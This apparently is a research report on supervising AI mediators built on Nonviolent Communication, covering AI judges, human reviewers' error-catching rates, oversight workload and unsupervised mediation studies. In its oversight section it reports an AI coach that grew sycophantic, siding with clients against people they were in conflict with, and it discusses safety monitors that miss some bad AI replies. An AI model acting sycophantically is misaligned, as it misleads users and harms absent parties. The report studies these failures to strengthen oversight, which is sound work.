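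The lowest figure was for how clearly the AI stated its limits. One psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of the answers a 2 out of 5 and explained afterwards that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the AI suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one nearly always gave a 2, so the average of 3 represents neither view.

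NVC trainers could disagree in the same way about whether the AI should write the full classroom sentence or plain speech. Averaging their scores would reward something in between, so they need to discuss the disagreement and record a decision in the rubric. If one trainer sees a possible serious error, the group should discuss it even if the others saw nothing wrong.

Another response is to stop scoring whatever raters can't agree on. Huang and colleagues dropped two of their eleven therapy skills from training for this reason, one of which was guided discovery, in which a therapist asks questions to help a client work something out. Their model still improved on the dropped skills. But a mediation service should hesitate to do the same, because open questions are a large part of a mediator's job.

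### Whether an AI can judge instead

Trainers can't read every session, so a service will want an AI to go through the transcripts first. The best evidence that this could work is *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025). Three experts and several AI models rated 200 text conversations in which one person supported another, using 21 measures of empathic communication. Agreement was measured with a weighted kappa, which penalises a near miss less than a wide one. The median was 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts, and 0.58 among the experts. Crowdworkers agreed with the experts far less.

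The comparison slightly favours the AI because Kumar and colleagues compared it with the median of the three experts, which is steadier than any single expert, but compared the experts with each other in pairs. The AI did best on behaviour anyone can point to in a transcript, such as questions that encourage the other person to say more, where kappa reached 0.86. On whether the supporter had dismissed someone's emotions, its kappa was only 0.17, while pairs of experts reached 0.35 to 0.51. Politely worded dismissals are among the things a mediation service would most want a reviewer to catch.

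Experts also don't necessarily know how the conversation felt to the person receiving support. In one set of conversations, experts' ratings of the support agreed poorly with the recipients' own ratings (median kappa 0.11), so a service that wants to know whether Priya felt heard has to ask her.

Other studies found AI judges too generous. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four AI judges with three experts on 1,000 counselling conversations, each with ten possible replies. The AI judges rated empathy between 0.58 and 0.82 points higher than the experts did on a five-point scale. They ranked the systems that wrote the replies much as the experts did for guidance and information, but far less consistently for safety. These rankings use each system's average score, and picking the better of two systems is easier than finding one harmful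 reply among thousands.

*Mind Companion* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ten response pairs. An AI judge gave GPT-5.2 an overall score of 6.65, while eleven mental health professionals gave it 5.30, but the judge and the professionals ranked the systems in the same order. A service could therefore use an AI judge to compare an old prompt with a new one, without treating a high empathy score as a pass. In *ProMediate* (2025), by contrast, the AI judge rated AI mediators' messages about half a point lower than human annotators did, though the annotators were computer science students.

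An AI judge may be especially likely to overrate NVC systems. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) found that an AI judge gave credit for empathy even when it was stereotyped or superficial, and NVC systems can easily produce phrases like "I hear how frustrated you are." *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that when one model writes and another judges, their errors can reinforce each other.

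Using several AI judges helps only up to a point. When Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 score their conversations as well, it also favoured the NVC rules. But it rated 75.6 per cent of Llama's conversations with the stubborn user under the ordinary prompt as escalated, while DeepSeek rated 64.4 per cent that way. *aipsy-judge* (2026) argues against averaging the scores when one judge disagrees with the rest on safety. A trainer should read every transcript that at least one judge flags, and a random sample of the rest to look for errors that all the judges missed.

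### Scores for a whole session

A reviewer can judge the rewording of Priya's complaint from a few lines. Other faults appear only over a whole session, such as the praise that Bergen and Kraus's critic missed as it built up message by message. To find these, the reviewer has to count how often the AI affirmed each side, see who made the concessions, and check whether the AI repeated anything from a private conversation in the joint one.

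Judging progress towards agreement also requires a view of the whole conversation. Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, criticise an earlier method in which an AI judge scored every topic at every turn, so that a remark about one topic could disturb the scores for the others. Their own judge reads the conversation once, after it has ended, finds the turns that bear on each topic, and changes that topic's score only at those turns. On 1,844 short exchanges from simulated disputes, this judge's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with those of two experts, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.37 for the earlier method.

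Yun and colleagues measured only consensus, leaving fairness, satisfaction and the repair of trust to future research. If Priya gave in just to end the argument, the session would probably still score well on consensus. Whole-session review therefore needs some measure of how freely each party agreed, which must come partly from the parties themselves.

### What the records cost

Reviewing a whole session requires a complete record of it, and the confidentiality of mediation limits how many such records researchers can get. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built simulations from 330 real disputes released by China's Supreme People's Court, which had left out the mediation itself to protect privacy. Shen's family quarrels and Yun's disputes are also simulated, so those labels and judges may work less well on real sessions.

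The service should ask the parties separately whether a trainer may read the transcript and whether a company may train a model on it, because agreeing to use an AI mediator covers neither. Both parties have to agree, since the transcript contains the words of both. It makes sense to ask again after the session, when they know what they said. If a party later changes their mind, the service can delete the transcript or take their message out of the prompt, but it can't easily remove what a fine-tuned model learned from them. The people who refuse probably include many with the most to fear, so the sessions that trainers review won't be typical.

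Redacting names and other identifying details protects people less than it seems to, because anyone on Priya's street would still recognise the dispute. Heavier redaction would remove the history that Shen's raters relied on to interpret what people said. For the prompt and the test set, the trainer can instead invent a dispute that should bring out the same fault, perhaps one about a shared washing machine, and confirm that the old version of the AI still gets it wrong. She then doesn't need to use any of Priya's words. The service can keep a count of how often the fault occurs.

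Once the review is over and the complaint deadline has passed, the service can delete the full transcript and keep the labels and invented cases. Until then, it should store private conversations separately from joint ones and limit who can open them.

The company that supplies the AI may also keep a copy. Kim's *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI* (December 2026) warns that people who put unredacted records or settlement proposals into unvetted AI tools risk letting a third party retain them and accidentally losing attorney-client privilege. She recommends specific contract terms and checks before the mediation. Her advice is for companies and their lawyers, but a mediator who pastes a private session into a chatbot runs a similar risk with someone else's secrets. The mediator should first know how long the vendor keeps the text, whether its staff can read it, and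 whether it trains models on it. If an AI judge comes from a second company, the mediator should check that vendor too.

To protect privacy, a service could run an open model on its own computer instead of using a vendor. Sun and colleagues ran their assistants on a single graphics card, though they used much larger models to judge the results. Such small models are far behind the best commercial ones, so a service would have to measure on its own test set how many more mistakes they make.

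## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Each level of supervision depends on the reviewer noticing when the AI is wrong. Nobody appears to have measured how often certified NVC trainers or mediators notice these errors. The closest evidence is mixed and comes from doctors, tutors and therapists who check AI messages.

The experiment that most resembles approving AI messages before they are sent involved 20 primary care doctors around Baltimore and Washington. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, each doctor checked 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. The errors were a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on Covid vaccines, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug.

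At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and between 35 and 45 per cent sent the faulty replies unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the same study by Biro and colleagues. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

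The study was small and had no comparison group of doctors writing their own replies, who would have made mistakes too. Still, a mediator who approves AI drafts does much the same job as the doctors in the study. Most drafts are fine, all of them read well, and a dangerous one may be a pleasant message about compromise to someone who is afraid of the other party.

### Following the AI, and missing what it misses

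Automation bias leads to errors of commission, when people follow bad advice from a machine, and errors of omission, when they overlook a problem the machine did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) takes this distinction from human factors research. A mediator makes an error of commission if she approves a lopsided compromise because the AI proposed it. She makes an error of omission if the AI's summary doesn't mention fear and she therefore fails to notice that a party sounds frightened.

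*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent and the most experienced readers' from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. In a smaller study, ten breast-screening readers looked at cancers that the AI had failed to mark. Their median detection rate was 39 per cent with the AI and 71 per cent without it. Both experiments contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see, so they show that AI errors can mislead reviewers but give little indication of how large the effect usually is.

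Knowing about AI may not be enough to protect reviewers from its errors. Sánchez also describes 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The study had no comparison group of untrained doctors, so the course may have helped a little. In another experiment, the same bad advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

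Reviewers catch some kinds of error far more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people online to check figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, against the companies' own tables. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors like swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category, but just 31 per cent of errors they could recognise only by applying the rules printed on the screen. A breach of confidence in a mediation probably belongs in that last group, because the sentence that reveals the confidence reads well and is wrong only under a rule about what someone said in private.

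Beck and colleagues also found that people flagged fewer errors when they had to type in the right answer. An approval screen should therefore let a mediator reject a draft with one click, without writing a replacement. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference.

Asking the AI to explain each draft can make reviewers more likely to over-rely on it. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the party's exact words would make a draft easier to check than a paragraph of reasoning would.

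A better-supported remedy is for the reviewer to record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that experiments have found this reduces over-reliance, although people like it less than an easier interface. In the dispute over Sunday pick-ups, the mediator could write "ask about Sundays, nothing about his job" before opening the draft. The friendly message about a hard time at work would then contradict her note. Doing this forty times in a session would be tiresome, so she might do it only for proposals and messages that follow a private conversation.

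### Evidence that reviewers do better

People don't always defer to machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the American public with West Point cadets on military decisions. The public followed incorrect AI advice 9.0 per cent of the time and the cadets 3.9 per cent, and both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. The experiment did not test errors of omission, which are harder for a mediator to notice.

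Checking has also worked well in some medical settings. Clinicians who reviewed notes made by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, according to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and medicine. A clinician can compare such a note with what she remembers. A mediator who was in the session can do the same, but a trainer who reads the transcript a week later can't.

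The best test of having people approve AI messages before they are sent in live conversations is a school maths trial. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi (2025) had 17 expert tutors check every message that an AI drafted for pupils in five British secondary schools. The tutors sent 74.4 per cent of the 3,617 drafts unedited. Their pupils did at least as well as those with a human tutor alone. They got the first question on the next topic right 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent for the other group, though this difference could be due to chance.

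The tutors most often edited for pace, with 44.3 per cent of their changes stopping the AI from questioning a pupil who had had enough. Another 19.5 per cent adjusted its tone or persona. A mediator might want to make similar changes when the AI keeps asking about feelings after both parties are ready to discuss dates.

After the trial, the tutors reviewed the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten and found no harmful content and only five factual errors, which the team reports as 0.1 per cent of all drafts. The review didn't cover drafts that tutors had approved unchanged, so any errors in those were not counted. The trial shows that approval can work smoothly with a good AI, but it doesn't measure how many errors the tutors missed.

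### Planting errors on purpose

A service can measure what its reviewers miss by planting a known number of errors for them to catch. This is safe when the review takes place after the session. In a live session, the software must block any draft containing a planted error, even if the mediator approves it.

The test should include omissions as well as bad sentences. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them places where Litvak had deleted information. Human reviewers can also do badly at finding planted errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.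 For a mediator, a good test would be a polite rewording of the tenant's complaint that leaves out her demand for a repair.

A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how well a reviewer catches them. If she catches 14 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be between 46 and 88 per cent. If she catches 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 79 per cent. Even then, the result may overstate how many natural errors she would catch, because planted errors can be easier to spot (*Counting the Bandages*, 2026).

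The service should also tell reviewers afterwards which errors it planted. Steigerwald and colleagues found that counsellors quickly lost trust in their AI assistant when it made mistakes. Some distrust is useful, but a mediator who thinks the AI made the planted errors may stop reading its good drafts.

### Whether people and AI do better together

A careful reviewer can also make a good draft worse. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

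Results varied widely around this average. Combinations of people and AI showed losses when the task was to make a decision, and did better when it was to create something. They also showed gains when people were better than the AI at the task, presumably because those people could better judge when to overrule it. Reviewing a draft can involve both deciding whether to approve it and rewriting it, which is creative work, so the results don't clearly show whether the combination would help or hurt in mediation.

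The comparison is also demanding. A supervised AI might write slightly worse messages on average than the same AI alone and still cause less harm, if the supervisor stops the few that would frighten someone or reveal a secret. Vaccaro and colleagues did not examine mediation, and most of their experiments predate today's language models.

Later results are still mixed. Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. A later trial on patient care found a modest improvement with GPT-4, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

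Combining radiologists with AI clearly helped in breast screening. A Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women compared AI-supported reading with the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44 per cent less reading. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to something a clinician can easily check. A marked spot on a scan is easy to check, and in a mediation, a highlighted sentence is easier to check than a recommended settlement.

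### Two per cent over forty messages

Even a good catch rate leaves many faulty sessions, because a session contains many messages. If 2 per cent of an AI's messages contain a serious error, errors occur independently, and a session has 40 AI messages, the chance that all 40 are sound is 0.98^40, or about 0.45. About 55 per cent of sessions would therefore contain at least one serious error.

If a mediator catches 70 per cent of these errors before the messages go out, the rate per message falls from 2 to 0.6 per cent. The chance of getting through 40 messages without a serious error is then 0.994 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 0.79, so about 21 per cent of sessions would still contain one.

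| Share of errors caught | Sessions in which a serious error reaches the parties |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| One-third, as among the 20 doctors | 42% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 91% | 7% |
| 98.7% | 1% |

The 2 per cent error rate is invented, and a good current model with a careful prompt might do much better. At an error rate of 0.2 per cent, about 8 per cent of sessions would contain an error without review, and 2.4 per cent would with review by the mediator who catches 70 per cent of errors.

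In reality, errors cluster, because an AI that has misunderstood something, such as who owns the flat, will go on misunderstanding it. If one session in five has four errors and the rest have none, the average is still 0.8 errors per session. A mediator with a 70 per cent chance of catching each error would then miss at least one in about 15 per cent of all sessions.

Her own mistakes may cluster too. She misses all four errors if she shares the AI's misunderstanding about the flat, and otherwise catches them all. Errors then reach the parties in only 6 per cent of sessions, but in those sessions all four get through. An average of 0.24 errors per session reach the parties in all three versions, but the versions differ in how many people are hurt and how badly.

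Clustering can help an alert mediator catch AI errors, because one strange message gives her a reason to reread the earlier ones. But it makes errors harder to catch if they come in the angriest sessions, when she has the least time to read.

The obvious way to catch more errors is to add a second reviewer. If two people each catch 70 per cent of errors independently, together they catch 91 per cent, and the share of faulty sessions falls to 7 per cent. But two NVC trainers with the same schooling may well overlook the same errors, in which case the second adds much less. A mediator and a trainer would probably make a better pair, since the mediator knows about coercion and settlements and the trainer listens for blame disguised as a feeling.

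The second reader could also be an AI. Litvak found that the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, while the best single system caught 71, because they missed different things. He did not count false alarms, which would take up a mediator's time. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups of doctors and AI were more accurate than either alone across more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases, again because their errors differed. The critic's failure to catch the excess praise suggests that a copy of the model that wrote the draft is a poor choice of second reader.

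### How many sessions trainers could read

People in Beck's experiment took about 50 seconds to check one figure. At that speed, checking 40 AI messages would take 33 minutes, and reading what the parties wrote might bring the total to 45. If each of the roughly 900 certified trainers spent five hours a week reviewing AI sessions, each could read six or seven a week, and together they could read about 6,000.

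The number falls to 3,000 with two readers per session, and to about 3,000 if a trainer has to approve messages live for an hour and a half. These figures are generous, because many trainers won't want the work and some don't share a language with the parties. If a third of the trainers took part, they could read 2,000 sessions a week. *Non-Violent Communication Happyness* mentions hundreds more independent trainers and practice facilitators, so a service that accepted them could review somewhat more.

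A single successful product could exceed all of this. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that people in therapy use between appointments. It held 352,649 conversations in about ten months, or roughly 8,000 a week.

Scult and colleagues don't think clinicians should read all of an AI's output, even if enough clinicians were available. They cite vigilance research that found even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. As an AI improves, its errors become rarer and reviewing becomes duller, so a reviewer's approval may become weaker evidence that the output is sound.

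Their alternative focuses human review on the conversations most likely to need it. One AI monitors each conversation for danger and can pause it and notify the client's therapist. Another scores every conversation afterwards. Licensed clinicians then read the safety events, a larger share of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and a random sample of the rest.

Under this arrangement, the clinicians noticed a problem that matters for mediation. The coach agreed with clients' descriptions of people they were in conflict with, and it adopted more of the client's view as a conversation went on. After the company reduced how much of the earlier conversation the model could see, the model's sycophancy scores improved.

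Clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. That ratio alone doesn't show what share of the poor conversations the AI failed to flag. For example, an AI might flag 100 of 1,000 conversations, with 20 poor conversations among those flagged and 45 among the other 900. The flagged conversations would be four times as likely to be poor, but more than two-thirds of the poor conversations would have no flag. Scult and colleagues write that their flags capture a substantial share of the problems, but don't give the figure. All five researchers have ties to the company, Grow Therapy, as employees, an adviser or a research collaborator.

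Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested their monitor on 100 invented therapy conversations that clinicians had written to contain various dangers. It detected every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm, but only 74 per cent of those in which the AI therapist responded badly to such signs and 68 per cent of those in which the AI was rude or otherwise inappropriate. A monitor of this kind seems better at detecting a person in danger than another AI's bad answer.

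The workload for human reviewers can be manageable. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which 8 per cent of participants set off an alert. Clinicians reviewed every alert, and none required a phone call, though the pilot had excluded people at high risk.

In a mediation service, the risky moments include the first message after a private session, any proposed term, any mention of fear or threats, and the final agreement. A human could approve the AI's output at each of these points and check only a sample of the reminders and agenda notes later.

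The same research on attention supports limiting reviewers' workload. A trainer could review for half an hour at a time and then do something else. This is only a rough guide, since reading other people's quarrels is probably more absorbing than watching a machine. The number of live sessions at once should also be limited, because a mediator with three quarrels open has less time to read each draft. Managers would find it attractive to have mediators handle several sessions at once, as tutors did in the maths trial, where 82.4 per cent thought the AI's most useful feature was that it let them support several pupils simultaneously.

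Doctors may spend longer editing AI replies to patients than they would spend writing their own, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). If the same is true of mediators, those whose service expects them to handle more cases will do so by reading the AI's work less carefully.

### Skills that fade

A reviewer needs the skill that the AI is taking over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, and erodes their ability to do it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) applies her argument to AI.

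There is little direct evidence. Sánchez found one study, of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. They found growths called adenomas in 28.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it in the three months afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop.

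In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, Van Zyl (2026) expects something similar among psychologists but acknowledges that much of the evidence comes from medicine. He also worries about newcomers, because people who have always had an AI's suggestions may never learn to come up with their own. A new mediator who starts by approving drafts could be in that position after a few hundred sessions.

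By contrast, three of the five maths tutors the researchers interviewed had picked up new ways of teaching from the AI, such as asking a pupil why she chose an answer. Reviewers can evidently learn from good drafts, at least if they already know the job. Sánchez proposes auditing how well clinicians work without AI, though nobody has tested whether this helps. Mediators could run every fifth session without AI, which would keep them in practice and show whether their own questions were getting worse.

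### Blame without control

When a faulty message gets through, the parties will probably blame the person who approved it. She may have had twenty seconds to read it, with two other sessions open and no power to change the AI's prompt. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", a phrase that *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites. The person takes the blame and so protects the rest of the system, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

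Sánchez notes that doctors may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong AI recommendation, and for ignoring the AI if they reject a correct one. He cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Sokol advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice. A mediator could do that for proposals, but hardly for every message.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues more broadly against relying on human reviewers. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people can't do what most such policies require of them. He thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

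Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people can't refuse, whereas parties in mediation can turn down a proposal. His general conclusion also seems too harsh given the speech-recognition notes and the breast-screening trial. But the doctors who missed two-thirds of the errors are the kind of reviewer he had in mind, and a trainer who has to approve forty drafts in a morning might be too.

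Green wants an organisation to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed human oversight works, and to submit its evidence for public approval. He does not conclude that the algorithm should work alone. A mediation service could follow his proposal on a small scale by planting errors in practice sessions, publishing how many its reviewers caught, and giving those reviewers the power to stop a session or have the prompt changed.

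## What happens when AI mediates without supervision

If reviewers are scarce and miss many errors, letting the AI work alone may sometimes help more people than supervising it. About 900 certified trainers can't reach most of the people who have a quarrel, and many people who do get to a mediator have had little preparation. If a trainer must check the AI's work, people the trainers can't reach won't get its help. The AI may not do the job much worse than professional mediators, since it prepared students about as well as they did in Bergen and Kraus's small study.

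Colleges face the same shortage. Heterodox Academy, which promotes open debate in universities, asks how students could practise disagreeing without "an army of highly trained TAs in every class". Spritz, the AI mediator in *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication*, is meant to fill a similar gap in short-lived project teams, which often have nobody skilled at leading a discussion.

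On this access argument, the AI only has to do better than whatever people would otherwise have, which is often nothing, even if it does worse than a trainer. Suppose a service has 1,000 disputes and enough trainers to supervise the AI in 100 of them. It could turn the other 900 away or let the AI handle them alone. Suppose also that, without supervision, the AI settles a dispute that would otherwise have stayed unsettled in one case in ten, and does serious harm in 5 per cent of cases. Taking on the 900 then adds 90 settlements and 45 cases of harm, which is worthwhile only if a harm is less than twice as bad as a settlement is good. That might be true in disputes over lost parcels, but it is very unlikely in custody disputes where one parent is afraid of the other.

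These figures are invented. Researchers have begun to measure how many more settlements an unsupervised AI produces, but they know much less about how often it does serious harm.

### An AI mediator, a novice or nobody

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared an AI mediator with a human mediator and with no mediator. Hale and Gratch asked 164 people to play an online seller in a dispute with a buyer. The buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller refuses a refund, saying the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a negative review of the other. The two have to settle the refund, both reviews and any apologies.

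The human mediators were 50 crowd workers who had read a short page of instructions. The AI mediator received nearly the same text. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue, and could speak after every message.

The AI used two models to decide whether to intervene and what to say. GPT-5 mini, the smaller and faster one, read each new message and rated from 1 to 10 how much the conversation needed a mediator. Reasons to intervene included personal attacks, deadlock, misunderstandings and impossible demands. If the rating was above 7, the full GPT-5 wrote a message, which went straight to both sides. Otherwise the AI stayed silent. Hale and Gratch took this threshold from an earlier test on recorded disputes, where it led the AI to intervene more often in those that failed.

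| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended with one side walking away | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | None |
| Chances to speak used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | None |
| Seller's negative emotion | Fell from 0.24 to 0.18 | No significant change | No significant change |

The impasse rate was lowest with the AI, but the three rates did not differ significantly, and chance alone would often produce differences this large. The true difference between the AI and the human mediators could plausibly be anything from 30 percentage points in the AI's favour to 8 points against it. The comparison with no mediator is more relevant to the access argument. The AI's impasse rate was 7 points lower than the rate with no mediator, not far from the 10 points in the invented example, but the true difference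 could easily be zero.

The evidence that negative emotion fell is stronger. GPT-4.1 scored the anger, fear and sadness in the seller's messages on a scale from 0 to 1, and Hale and Gratch compared the scores just before and after each intervention. For disputes without a mediator, they used the points where GPT-5 mini would have stepped in. This was sensible, because angry people sometimes cool down by themselves. Positive emotion also rose after the AI spoke, but not significantly more than in the other two groups.

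The scores are rough. When people rated 50 of the sellers' messages, their ratings correlated moderately with GPT-4.1's for anger (0.58), but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). The AI therefore probably made the sellers' wording less angry, but we can't tell from these scores whether it could reassure someone who is frightened.

### More trade-offs, and perhaps better deals

A trade-off helps most when the two sides care about different things. To measure the scope for this, Hale and Gratch asked each seller to divide 100 points among the issues and compared the result with the buyer's priorities:

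integrative potential = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sides' priorities

Cosine similarity is 1 when both sides divide their points in the same proportions, and 0 when they care about entirely different issues. The buyer always gave 57 points to the refund, 16 to removing the seller's review, 14 to keeping its own review up and 13 to an apology. Suppose a seller gives 70 points to removing the buyer's review and 10 to each of the other issues. The similarity is then about 0.41 and the integrative potential 0.59. If the buyer gets a full refund and takes its review down, the buyer scores 57 points on those two issues and the seller 70, for a total of 127. If the seller keeps the money and the buyer's review stays up, the total is 24.

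In disputes with high potential, sellers scored more points with the AI mediator than with a human one (p = 0.04). The two sides' combined points were also higher with the AI, but that difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and the difference in buyers' points was not significant. A walkout counted as zero points, so the combined score reflects both how often people agreed and how good their agreements were.

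The AI's suggestions were also more specific. One human mediator said that both sides would have to make some compromises. The AI proposed complete deals, such as a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for shipping, after which both sides would update their reviews.

However, its competitors were novice crowd workers, and a professional might have done much better. The crowd workers also earned a bonus only if the parties agreed, which gave them a reason to push for a deal. GPT-4o played the buyer in every dispute, so no two people argued. An AI buyer may accept a sensible package more readily than a furious customer would. The sellers learned only afterwards which of the other participants were AI.

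Hale and Gratch did not include a group in which a human approved the AI's drafts, so supervision might have improved or worsened these results. A trainer would have had reason to question one package that included a 20 per cent store credit, although the dispute was only about the refund, reviews and apologies. Another package began by listing what each side wanted, which would be a breach of confidence if the AI took this from their private points rather than from what they had said in the chat.

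She might also object that the AI offered solutions before asking why the review mattered so much to the seller. Hale and Gratch think the AI leans towards evaluative mediation, in which the mediator suggests outcomes. A suggested outcome wasn't enough to settle one of the human-mediated disputes. The mediator proposed a refund in exchange for the jersey, and both sides accepted that part, but then they fought over an apology, the issue that each side valued least on average. The seller declared that he didn't negotiate with customers like this, and the talks collapsed. A trainer might have heard a need for respect behind the demand for an apology, but nobody has tested whether asking about it would have saved the deal.

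### When the AI should keep quiet

An AI that works alone has to judge both when to speak and what to say. *ProMediate* tests both in simulated negotiations. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties in six training exercises from Harvard Law School, on subjects such as healthcare and environmental policy. Some parties were competitive, some were accommodating, some tended to avoid contentious topics, and some had no set style.

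The researchers compared two AI mediators with having no mediator. The basic one followed simple prompts about when and how to intervene. The "socially intelligent" one looked for clashing views of the issues, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and poor communication. If these seemed urgent enough, it considered three ways to respond and used the one it rated highest. Another AI scored how much the parties agreed at each turn. The table gives the percentage-point rise in agreement from the first ten turns to the last ten, averaged over 30 conversations.

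| Style of the simulated parties | No mediator | Basic AI | Socially intelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

Compared with no mediator, the socially intelligent AI added just under four points with both accommodating and competing parties. For the competing parties, who made little progress without help, that was an increase of more than half. With parties who preferred to settle easy topics first, both AI mediators did worse than no mediator. The researchers think frequent interventions can disrupt a consensus developing by itself. Every party was a language model, so real couples or colleagues might react differently, but the result is a good reason not to assume that an extra message is harmless.

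An AI judge also rated how well each intervention dealt with the problems in the conversation. These ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.01) with whether agreement then rose faster. Competing parties may reject even a good suggestion, and a good question may reveal a hidden disagreement, which lowers agreement for a while.

A trainer who reviews transcripts should therefore check when the AI spoke as well as what it said. She could find every message kind and fair and still overlook that two people had almost solved the problem before the AI interrupted them. She should also mark the places where the AI should have spoken but didn't. Live monitoring would come too late to prevent an interruption.

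Spritz intervenes more forcefully. It scores the ten latest messages for tension and, if the score reaches 0.7 out of 1, pauses the group chat, questions each member in private and posts an anonymous summary. Its designers chose 0.7 without testing other values. Members are also easy to identify from the summary, because each team has one person representing technology, one representing business and one representing design. If the summary mentions a member who wants to fix the software first, the others know who it is. To prevent this, a human would have to read the summary before Spritz posts it.

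### Couples who check their own messages

*SpeakSoftly*, a chat app for couples, lets the sender decide what gets sent. When someone tries to send an aggressive message, the AI holds it back and shows them a prompt that their partner can't see. The sender can rewrite the message, ignore the advice or press "skip". The AI never sends its own version. On request, it also analyses the recent conversation and explains what both partners may be feeling and needing.

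The researchers tested three levels of intervention. The Basic Reminder only announces that it has detected verbal aggression. The Neutral Guide goes through the four NVC components in a flat tone and suggests a new wording. The Empathetic Guide gives similar advice in a warm tone and rewards a successful revision with a thumbs-up and points on a private scoreboard.

In the first phase, 18 couples argued about real disagreements in four 16-minute sessions, one at each level and one without AI. The researchers left out topics that the couples rated as trivial or especially threatening. After some exclusions, they analysed questionnaires from 31 people.

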